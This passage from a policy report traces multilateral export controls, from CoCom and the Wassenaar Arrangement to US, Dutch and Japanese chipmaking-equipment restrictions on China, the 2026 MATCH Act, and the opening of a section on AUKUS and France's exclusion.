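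Membership did not ensure compliance. Neither government appears to have knowingly approved the sale, but both relied on what the companies told them, and the American government argued that both had lacked adequate penalties. This was not the only leak. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports that a Norwegian inquiry found most of the Kongsberg controls in question had gone to other European countries, where buyers attached them to milling equipment and re-exported them to the Soviet Union.

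Membership did make the breach easier to correct. The United States could raise the evidence at CoCom and ask Japan and Norway to enforce commitments they had already made. Both countries then strengthened their laws, and in 1988 CoCom's members began to work out common standards for licensing and enforcement.

### How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

Historians and economists have disagreed about this since the 1950s. Strange (1958) argued in *The Strategic Trade Embargoes* that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, showed that the embargo had failed to hold back Soviet technology. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who published a history of the embargo in 1968, also thought it had done little damage to the Soviet economy.

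The OTA recorded opposing views of CoCom's effects in 1979. Some people thought the Soviet Union had made most of its technological breakthroughs by obtaining Western technology and would have been a more formidable military opponent without CoCom. Others thought embargoes encouraged it to become self-sufficient. Officials in Europe and Japan generally expected that abolishing CoCom would make only a small difference, because their countries would still restrict weapons exports and the Soviet Union had few goods to exchange for Western technology.

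A related embargo in 1962 supports the more sceptical view. The United States used NATO to try to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it knew Britain would block the measure in CoCom. West Germany cancelled its contracts, but Britain ignored the order and other suppliers remained. The OTA found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

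The strongest evidence that CoCom worked probably comes from computers. The United States led the industry, few other countries could supply the most powerful machines, and the Soviet Union remained years behind. Even in this field, the embargo's effect is hard to separate from the Soviet economy's own difficulty in developing and spreading new technology. CoCom probably imposed delays and extra costs in fields where its members controlled most of the supply, and achieved much less elsewhere.

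The embargo's effect on China may have been more political than economic. In *Economic Cold War*, Zhang challenges the common view that sanctions rarely work, arguing that the embargo made China more dependent on Moscow and added to the strains in their alliance. If so, the China differential may have served an American aim even though it failed to stop the trade.

### Why CoCom ended

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In June 1990 the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a shorter core list and to relax controls for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Two years later they eased controls on exports to the former Soviet republics, which Western governments now wanted to help.

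They also set up a cooperation forum that offered reforming countries easier access to Western goods in return for adopting export controls. Britain favoured modest concessions at first and more as a country's controls improved, according to a summary of a British government paper, *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023). The United States worried that the new governments had more urgent problems and little understanding of export controls. It also opposed admitting China and Vietnam to the forum because they were not making major reforms. Japan wanted to expand trade with both and lobbied CoCom to relax its restrictions on them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan, U.S. at Odds on Exports to Vietnam, China* (1992).

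CoCom's members could no longer agree on a common adversary, and a group designed to deny technology to Moscow was poorly suited to getting Russia's help in controlling exports to other countries. They abolished it on 31 March 1994 but kept many of its controls in national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced CoCom in 1996.

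## The Wassenaar Arrangement: wide membership and a veto for each member

The Wassenaar Arrangement began with nearly twice as many members as CoCom and much looser rules. Its members promise to control exports of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each government decides alone which exports to allow. Russia, once the main target of Western controls, is a full member and can block any change to the shared control lists. It has blocked several changes since invading Ukraine in 2022, and other members have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement.

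### Why CoCom's former targets joined

CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to replace it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) records which countries joined them. Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, which had cooperated with CoCom without being members, entered the talks in March 1994. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia followed in September 1995. Argentina, South Korea, Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine joined in 1996, bringing the number of founding members to 33.

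Western governments were by then more worried about weapons reaching countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Russia and its former allies had large arms industries that were losing customers at home, and could have sold these countries whatever the West refused to supply. As members, Russia and its former allies would at least have to run export controls and report some of their sales.

The United States used Russia's wish to join as leverage. In June 1995 Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, promised Vice President Al Gore that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and complete existing ones by the end of 1999. Washington then supported Russia's entry. Russia renounced the promise in 2000 but kept its seat, because the United States could no longer withhold membership.

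A group this varied could agree only on weak rules. In CoCom, a single objection could stop another member's sale, but Wassenaar's founding text makes each sale the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a laser on the arrangement's Sensitive List to a buyer in a non-member state, and Italy approves essentially the same sale a year later. Italy breaks no rule, but it must tell the other members within 60 days. If the laser is only on the basic dual-use list, Italy does not have to tell them.

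The text also states that the arrangement is not directed against "any state or group of states". According to the Arms Control Association, members have not agreed on which countries they should be concerned about.

Even these terms were hard to settle. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, adjourned without consensus and did not finish its work until July. Russia and Ukraine stated for the record that they regarded the dual-use list as only a reference list. France had the same reservation until 2009.

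### The admission criteria

The founding text lists several factors for members to consider when a state applies:

- whether it is "a producer/exporter of arms or industrial equipment respectively";
- whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference in its national controls, a test that members added in 2003;
- its non-proliferation policies, including its adherence to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to the guidelines of the other export-control regimes;
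- "its adherence to fully effective export controls".

Under the text, admission of new participants is also "based on consensus", so members can still refuse a state that does well on every test.

Members have applied the first test generously. Malta, which joined in 2005, has almost no arms industry, but it has a large plant that assembles and tests chips. The second test is the easiest to prepare for, since the lists are public and a candidate can adopt them before it applies. Mexico introduced controls on dual-use exports in 2011 and joined in January 2012 as the 41st member (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012). No inspectorate checks whether a candidate's controls are "fully effective", so existing members must judge this themselves.

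The test on treaties is flexible, because the founding text asks members only to take the factors "into consideration". A summary that members agreed in 1998 is stricter, saying a state "must" meet similar conditions. The founding text's looser wording made it possible to admit India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Only nine states have joined since 1996: Slovenia in 2004; Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta in 2005; South Africa in 2006; Mexico in 2012; and India in 2017. Five of them were new members of the European Union, and Croatia was a candidate to join it.

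The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members: every EU country except Cyprus, plus Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions that members reviewed current applications but does not name the applicants.

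### India, Cyprus, Israel and China

The published criteria do not explain which of these four states is a member:

| State | Makes relevant goods | Uses the Wassenaar lists | Party to the NPT | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes, since 2017 | No | Since December 2017 |
| Cyprus | Few | Yes, through EU law | Yes | No |
| Israel | Yes, including many arms | Yes, through its own laws | No | No |
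| China | Yes, on a very large scale | No, it has its own list | Yes | No |

Before India was admitted, it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, in June 2016. In April 2017 it expanded its national control list to cover Wassenaar's munitions and dual-use lists. China was meanwhile blocking India's bid for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because India had not signed the NPT. China could not block India at Wassenaar because China was not a member. Russia and the United States both supported India, according to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

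Membership does not entitle a state to buy anything from the other members. India's main commercial gain came from a separate American decision in August 2018, when BIS moved it to the upper tier of countries eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization exemption. BIS had placed Malta and South Africa in the lower tier, although they had joined Wassenaar more than a decade before India. Membership did give India a veto over later applicants, including its rivals China and Pakistan.

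Cyprus's claim to membership is about as good as Malta's. Both are small island states that joined the EU in 2004, and both must apply the EU's control list. Cyprus is reportedly excluded because Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, objects. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Wassenaar keeps its discussions confidential. Turkey has not kept Cyprus out of every export-control regime, since both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons.

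Excluding Cyprus has a practical drawback for the other members. Cyprus has one of the EU's largest shipping registers, but it does not receive Wassenaar's confidential notices of refused exports, which could help it spot suspicious cargo. The damage is limited because EU governments also tell one another about the exports they refuse.

Israel follows the lists without belonging to the group. It wrote Wassenaar's dual-use list into an export order in 2006 and based the controls in its 2007 defence export law partly on the munitions list. The arrangement has no observer category, so Israel has no formal status. It may prefer to stay outside, because members must report every six months on the major weapons they have delivered to non-members, and Israel is unusually discreet about its customers. India was admitted without signing the NPT, which suggests that Israel's refusal to sign need not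 rule it out, but an application would also need the consent of Turkey and Russia.

China's absence matters more, because it could supply many of the goods that members control. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and began discussions with Wassenaar the same year, but has never become a Wassenaar member. The United States and the EU have restricted arms sales to China since 1989, and would have little reason to give it a veto over controls meant partly to slow its military development. China has since built its own export-control system. In 2021 it also sponsored a United Nations resolution criticising undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes, which appealed to many developing countries that are also outside the regimes.

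### The control lists after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Members continued to meet after February 2022, but adding new technologies to the lists became much harder. The law firm Hogan Lovells attributes this to Russia's use of its veto. In its explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the European Commission likewise blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the export-control regimes made in 2024.

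Members still agree on some changes to the lists despite the veto. At the December 2025 plenary, they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, equipment for surveying the seabed, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also stopped controlling some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips, the items several members most wanted to add.

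Russia loses little by blocking additions to the Wassenaar control lists. Sanctions already stop most advanced economies from selling it such goods, whatever the lists contain. Blocking an entry can make it harder for those economies to coordinate controls on sales to other countries, including China. Russia can also use its veto to bargain.

The arrangement's latest published results are from December 2025. It scheduled its next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, with South Korea as chair, to coincide with its 30th anniversary.

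### Matching controls outside the consensus rule

Some members began to adopt the blocked controls separately, but with the same technical details. Spain introduced controls on quantum computers in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada followed in 2024. All four set the lowest threshold at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, for machines with a very low error rate. Machines with more qubits were controlled even if they made more errors. The four governments are unlikely to have chosen such an unusual number independently.

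The United States joined them on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced worldwide licence requirements for several technologies that Wassenaar had not listed, in its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). These included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, 3D printers and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, which are used in the most advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS gave these items their own series of control numbers so that exporters could tell them apart from goods on the multilateral lists.

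The rule also created the licence exemption for countries with equivalent controls. How easily an American company can export one of these items depends on the destination:

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Countries with equivalent controls on the item | Exempt from the licence requirement |
| Country Group A:1, which contains most Wassenaar members but not Russia or Ukraine | Licence needed, normally approved |
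| Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia | Licence needed, normally refused |
| All other countries | Licence needed, decided case by case |

Wassenaar's members therefore fall into several of these categories. South Korea, which was missing from the first list of exempt countries, was in the second category. Its companies could expect to receive the goods, but American suppliers had to apply for permission and wait. Russia sits on the Wassenaar committee that would have to approve these controls and is also one of their targets.

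The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this a new "plurilateral control regime", meaning one among a limited number of countries. A country qualifies by changing its own law, so no existing participant can veto its entry the way Turkey reportedly vetoes Cyprus's entry to Wassenaar. But BIS alone decides whether another country's controls are close enough to American ones, and it can revise the list of eligible countries without asking any of them.

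The EU took longer to find a common approach. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists, which Hogan Lovells notes could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. EU law partly addresses this by allowing one EU country to require a licence for goods on another's national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. It does not have to, so a company refused permission in Paris might be able to ship the same item from a subsidiary elsewhere in the EU.

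In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding the blocked items to the EU's common list. The Commission can legally update the list only to reflect commitments that EU states have accepted, including as members of the export-control regimes, and the regimes had not agreed to these controls. According to the Mondaq account of the proposal, the Commission would use that same power for items that some regime members had blocked and others supported. On 23 May 2025 the EU states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to them.

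The Commission added the items in September 2025, and the new list took effect that November in all 27 EU countries, so Cyprus has to enforce these controls. Turkey's reported objection keeps Cyprus out of Wassenaar's discussions, but Cyprus had a say in this decision as an EU member.

A second update followed in 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), it implements what Wassenaar and two other regimes agreed in 2025, along with more commitments that only the EU states had accepted. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists additions in force from 20 November, including more types of integrated circuit and equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on chips. The EU began these updates to get around one veto and now makes them routinely each year. In July the European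 Commission asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

A common list also makes it harder for an outside power to press EU governments one at a time. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, says this is one of the Commission's aims and cites American pressure on the Netherlands over chipmaking machines.

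### Replacing Wassenaar or keeping it

In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former senior American export-control official, and Emily Weinstein, a technology policy researcher, proposed a new regime of technologically advanced democracies. It would start with the countries that make the most important technologies and could pursue aims that Wassenaar was not designed for, such as keeping surveillance equipment from governments that abuse human rights. A less ambitious idea, often called "Wassenaar minus one", is for the other members to adopt any measures that Russia alone has blocked.

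A formal body would have some advantages over a set of matching national laws. Many governments can restrict only items that an international regime has agreed to control, which is why the EU needed its careful wording. Members could also exchange intelligence about buyers, settle technical definitions together and tell one another when they refuse a sale. Each government now has to arrange much of this separately.

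Expelling Russia is not a realistic alternative. The founding text has no procedure for expulsion, and every decision needs consensus, so Russia could presumably veto its own removal. Dissolving the group, as CoCom's members did in 1994, would also require Russia's agreement. The other members could, however, leave and form a new group without Russia.

Some Wassenaar members might not join a group that excluded Russia. Such a group would look more like an alliance against Russia, or against China, and India and South Africa could reasonably prefer to stay out. India buys Russian weapons and values its independence from both sides, and South Africa also has close relations with Moscow. Turkey has kept up a large trade with Russia and declined to join Western sanctions.

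The strongest argument for keeping Wassenaar is how widely governments use its lists. They form the basis of American and European controls on thousands of items, and non-members such as Israel copy them voluntarily. Wassenaar also holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries, which may find it easier to adopt standards from a body that includes India, South Africa and Russia than from a Western bloc. Ending the arrangement because it cannot add quantum computers would put at risk the existing agreement on missiles, explosives and night-vision equipment.

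Russia's participation is less valuable than it was, but probably still has some value. Russia remains one of the world's largest arms exporters, and Wassenaar is one of the few places where it has agreed to report deliveries to other governments. It is not publicly known whether its reports are complete. Keeping Russia as a member also carries a risk, because Russian officials can learn what Western militaries consider important from proposals to control new technologies. The other members can reduce this risk by discussing sensitive proposals without Russia first.

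Russia is a major exporter of conventional arms, but it makes very few quantum computers or advanced chips that other countries want to buy. Leaving it out would therefore weaken an agreement on arms but take almost nothing away from one on those technologies. This favours keeping Wassenaar for arms and older dual-use goods while a smaller group controls the newest technologies. The United States has not formally given up on combining the two, because its 2018 export-control law requires it to keep trying to add its new controls to the multilateral lists.

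## Chip 4 and the agreement on chipmaking equipment

In 2022 and 2023 the United States tried to organise two small groups of allies around chips, both outside Wassenaar. Chip 4 was meant to bring together the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The group met at least twice but never became an institution. In January 2023 Washington also reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China certain chipmaking machines. No government has published its terms, but within eight months both allies had new export rules in force.

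### Why Chip 4 never became an institution

The United States proposed Chip 4 during a global chip shortage that had halted car factories. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip 4 Alliance* dates the initiative to late 2021. Its formal name was the US East Asian Semiconductor Supply Chain Resiliency Working Group, which suggests a modest forum for preventing shortages. The think tank CFR described it as a way for Washington to formalise its chip cooperation with South Korea. Beijing and much of the press saw it as an attempt to contain China.

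The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, hosted a preliminary meeting in September 2022, and South Korea sent its top representative in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan says it discussed semiconductor supply chain resilience with ‘Chip 4’ countries*. Senior officials held their first meeting, by video, on 16 February 2023. An official told the Taipei Times (2023) that the meeting lasted an hour and did not cover export controls or China. The participants were considering a system to warn one another of coming shortages. Lee (2024), in *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, still called the alliance "proposed".

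South Korea had the most to lose. China and Hong Kong were buying about 60% of its chip exports, and its two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had each built a large part of their production capacity in China. The government also remembered how China had punished South Korean companies in 2016 and 2017 because it had agreed to host an American missile defence system. In September 2022 the head of Samsung's chip business said the company had told the government that it should seek China's understanding before negotiating. China was the largest trading partner of Japan and Taiwan too, but neither had as much of its chip production there.

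Taiwan's diplomatic status limited how formal the group could be. None of the other three governments recognises Taiwan as a state, so they could not easily sign a treaty with it or send ministers to a joint council. Instead, they held working-level talks through unofficial offices. A more formal arrangement would have angered Beijing, and South Korea wanted above all to avoid that.

Japan and South Korea were also in a trade dispute about chips. In July 2019, during a quarrel over Korean forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened controls on its exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. It kept the tighter controls until March 2023, a month after the video meeting. South Korean officials therefore had reason to doubt a supply-security group that included Japan, the one country that had recently threatened their supply.

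Governments sometimes overcome such obstacles when they badly want what a group offers, but it was never clear what Chip 4 offered. A warning system works only if companies reveal their orders and stocks, but Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC compete for the same customers. Lee objected that chip companies might end up taking political direction, in a cartel like OPEC. If the real aim was to deny China advanced chips, Chip 4 had the wrong members, because it left out the Netherlands.

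### Which countries make the machines

Chip plants build circuits in layers. Lithography projects the pattern of a layer onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Deposition adds a thin film to the wafer. Etching removes material according to the pattern. A plant repeats these steps many times for each wafer, so it cannot work without machines for all three.

American, Japanese and Dutch firms sell about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes which equipment each country's firms lead in. American firms dominate several kinds of deposition, etching and process-control equipment. Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most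 advanced type. Japanese firms also lead in the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. South Korea and Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips but only a few percent of the equipment.

The United States acted alone at first. On 7 October 2022 BIS, its export-control agency, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which aimed to stop Chinese companies from making chips beyond three thresholds:

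- processors at 16 nanometres or below, a label for a generation of technology and not a literal measurement;
- short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below;
- long-term memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers.

The rule listed 11 types of machine used only for chips this advanced, and BIS would by default refuse licences to sell them to Chinese-owned plants. For general-purpose machines, the restrictions depended on what the plant made. SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, could still buy general-purpose American machines for its 28-nanometre plants but not for those making 14-nanometre chips. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support advanced production in China, even if the equipment was not American.

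Foreign-owned plants in China got easier terms. BIS promised case-by-case review to companies from countries in its two trusted tiers, and soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment for their Chinese factories. The authorisations were worth more to Samsung than anything on the Chip 4 agenda. They also gave the US government leverage over South Korea, because US officials could decline to renew them.

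CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the missing American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Firms in both countries had the skills to enter the American firms' markets, but had stayed out because competing would have cost billions for a small share. Under the new rule, they could sell to the whole Chinese market without American competition. The estimate of a year or two is untested and seems short for machines this complicated. Still, the risk of backfill was serious enough that Washington needed the cooperation of both countries, and of few others.

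### An understanding without a text

Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands finished their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that day that the deal would extend some of the American controls to ASML and to Japan's Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and that no public announcement was planned. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it had two main parts: Japan and the Netherlands would restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and they would not let their firms replace the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

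The governments kept the agreement secret mainly because they feared Chinese retaliation. China had used trade restrictions to punish other governments, and a signing ceremony would have invited it to do so again. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained open. An informal agreement also suited the Dutch government, which had a thin majority and wanted to act without a new law. Part of the agreement might never have been published anyway, since a government can start refusing licences without changing any published rule.

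Neither ally could rely on the Wassenaar lists. They already covered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, and the Netherlands had stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019. They did not cover the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. For such machines, Wassenaar applied a test based on the smallest feature a machine can print:

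smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It is 1.35 for the best immersion machines, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The limit was 45 nanometres, so the controls did not cover these machines. The formula also ignores multiple patterning, in which a plant exposes the same layer several times to print finer features than one exposure allows. Russia could veto any change to the test.

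Each ally therefore wrote national rules. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, covering cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. It required individual licences for most of the world and simpler ones for 42 friendly destinations, including South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September, was based on a clause of EU law that lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule named China.

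This lets both governments say that their controls target a technology and not a country. It also leaves the three countries without a common list that they could hold each other to, whereas CoCom members at least argued over the same documents.

### Older machines and repairs

The Dutch rule covered immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay error is how far a machine misplaces one layer of a chip relative to the layer below. ASML's older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, fell just outside the rule, although a skilled chipmaker could use them to make advanced chips by patterning each layer several times.

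| Lithography type | In commercial use since | Dutch treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet | Late 2010s | No licences since 2019 |
| Immersion, newer models | Mid-2000s for immersion in general | Licence needed since September 2023 |
| Immersion, older models | Mid-2000s for immersion in general | Licence needed since September 2024 |
| Argon fluoride dry, krypton fluoride and I-line | Mid-1980s to late 1990s | Outside these controls |

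The United States closed part of the gap itself. American export law normally applies to a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reduced that share to zero for these older scanners when the buyer was an advanced Chinese plant. ASML then needed American permission for some sales that Dutch law allowed. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the two models, which returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government.

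Maintenance was a larger gap, because chip machines need spare parts, software updates and regular visits from the maker's engineers. After October 2022 Americans could no longer do this work at advanced Chinese plants without a licence, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could continue on terms set by their own governments. China had bought many immersion scanners before the rules changed, and a ban on new sales does little about those machines while their makers keep servicing them.

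The understanding left much of the equipment trade with China unrestricted. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, chipmakers in China spent $28.3 billion on equipment in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, when they accounted for 42% of the world market. ASML's sales to China rose from 14% of its revenue in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands in December 2023, nearly eleven times as much as a year earlier, as buyers hurried to take delivery before Dutch licences ran out.

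These figures do not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies were stockpiling and much of what they bought was for older kinds of chip, which the three governments had chosen not to restrict. ASML also had machines to spare because customers elsewhere were cutting their orders in 2023. But some of the equipment was evidently used to make advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines, well beyond the 16-nanometre threshold that Washington had set ten months earlier.

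The understanding held best for EUV scanners, which only ASML makes and China has still not been able to buy. It did less to stop replacement sales of other equipment, some from countries outside the understanding. In early 2023, CSIS had urged Washington to bring in South Korea, which has a small but sophisticated toolmaking industry, and Germany, whose firms make key parts for ASML.

### The foreign direct product rule and its exemptions

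In December 2024 BIS used American law to reach the suppliers that remained outside. It relied mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions, each covering a particular combination of goods, destinations and buyers. The 2020 version that cut Huawei off from its chip suppliers targeted only that company.

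BIS added two more in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One covers the most advanced equipment, whoever in China is buying it. The other covers a much wider range of equipment but only when a designated Chinese company, such as one that runs an advanced plant, is involved in the sale. A foreign-made machine falls under either version if any one of these is true:

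1. Its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it.
2. Its maker built it in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology.
3. It contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The third condition accounts for most of the rule's reach. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a deposition machine to its own design, with no American parts. Its controller chip comes from a Taiwanese plant that uses American etching tools, so the machine contains a product of American technology, and the company may need a licence from Washington to sell it to a designated plant in China. BIS believes practically every chip has passed through at least one American tool, so it tells exporters to assume that any machine with a chip in it is covered.

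The United States had no such power over Britain when London abandoned the China differential in 1957.

BIS then exempted the 33 countries listed in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024): Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and every EU country except Cyprus and Malta. A machine shipped from one of them needs no American licence under the new rules unless the seller has a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Any other country can get an exemption for the most advanced equipment by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones.

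The rules for sales to designated Chinese companies depend on where a machine ships from and where its seller has its headquarters:

| Shipped from | Seller's headquarters | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan or another exempt country | Any country not under a US arms embargo | Not needed |
| South Korea | Any country not under a US arms embargo | Needed for one group of machines, including older immersion scanners, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
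| Taiwan or Malaysia | An exempt country | Needed for the same group of machines |
| Taiwan or Malaysia | Taiwan, South Korea or another country that is not exempt | Needed for a much wider range |

BIS says it exempted these governments because they belong to multilateral export-control regimes and have the legal authority to control the key equipment, but this cannot fully explain the list. South Korea belongs to all four regimes and is not exempt, while Iceland is exempt and does not belong to Wassenaar. Most of the 33 countries also did not have to give anything up. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted valuable exports, but Greece and Latvia had few or none to restrict. In effect, BIS took the upper tier of its existing system of trusted countries and removed Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey.

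South Korea is the only one of those four with a significant equipment industry, and it had not adopted matching controls. Leaving it out put pressure on the one upper-tier country whose firms could backfill much of the restricted supply. Taiwan had publicly promised to help enforce the American rules of October 2022, but its diplomatic status keeps it out of all the regimes, so it could not meet the stated test whatever it did at home. It could still have earned the narrower exemption by matching American controls. The list of 33 had not changed by December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, although South Korea and Taiwan both later had a part in Pax Silica, a broader American-led group.

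### The attempt to compel alignment in 2026

Sales to China remained high. In October 2025 the House select committee on China reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Three of the five are American, so American controls had gaps as well as allied ones. But American firms complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could sell to plants that were off limits to American companies.

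The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act followed on 2 April 2026, with the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, among its sponsors. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

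The bill would ban the sale and servicing of critical tools at advanced Chinese plants. CNAS (2026), a think tank that supports the bill, says these tools include immersion lithography and cryogenic etching machines, and that plants in China under American or allied control could continue operating as before. Samsung and SK Hynix would therefore be much better protected than ASML. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). That would override the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in 2024.

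IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China's share of the company's revenue has fallen to about 20% this year, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* ("US plans to tighten chip equipment exports to China, Dutch parliament backs ASML"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). ASML argues that a ban would lead China to develop its own machines faster. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for older machines, which Chinese firms are closer to copying. It is weaker for servicing, because a plant cannot quickly find someone else to maintain an ASML scanner. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, has also objected.

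European governments object mainly to being compelled. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly.

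Compliance could now be risky as well. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) notes that in April 2026 China issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. An allied government that quietly restricted its exports in 2023 could present the decision as its own. That would be much harder if it acted within 150 days of an American ultimatum, and Beijing would have a clearer reason to retaliate.

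The bill would also make the controls harder to bargain over. American administrations have so far set them by regulation and can change them at will, but the MATCH Act would write them into law, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. That might reassure allies who fear that Washington will relax its restrictions once they have given up their sales. But the president would be less free to offer allies exemptions or more time, which is how the United States secured Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

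Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, and its terms were still under negotiation. The threat is credible because ASML's scanners contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. If the bill became law, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would have a strong incentive to replace American parts where they could. Replacing them would take many years but would gradually weaken the foreign direct product rule, which only works while other countries' machines depend on American technology.

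## AUKUS and the exclusion of France

France was Australia's partner in designing submarines until September 2021, when Australia dropped it and formed AUKUS with Britain and the United States. France had not applied to join and did not know the group was being created. But the three governments still made a decision about membership when they left out an ally that already shared classified submarine technology with Australia and had territory and forces in the Indo-Pacific, the region AUKUS focused on.

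### The French contract

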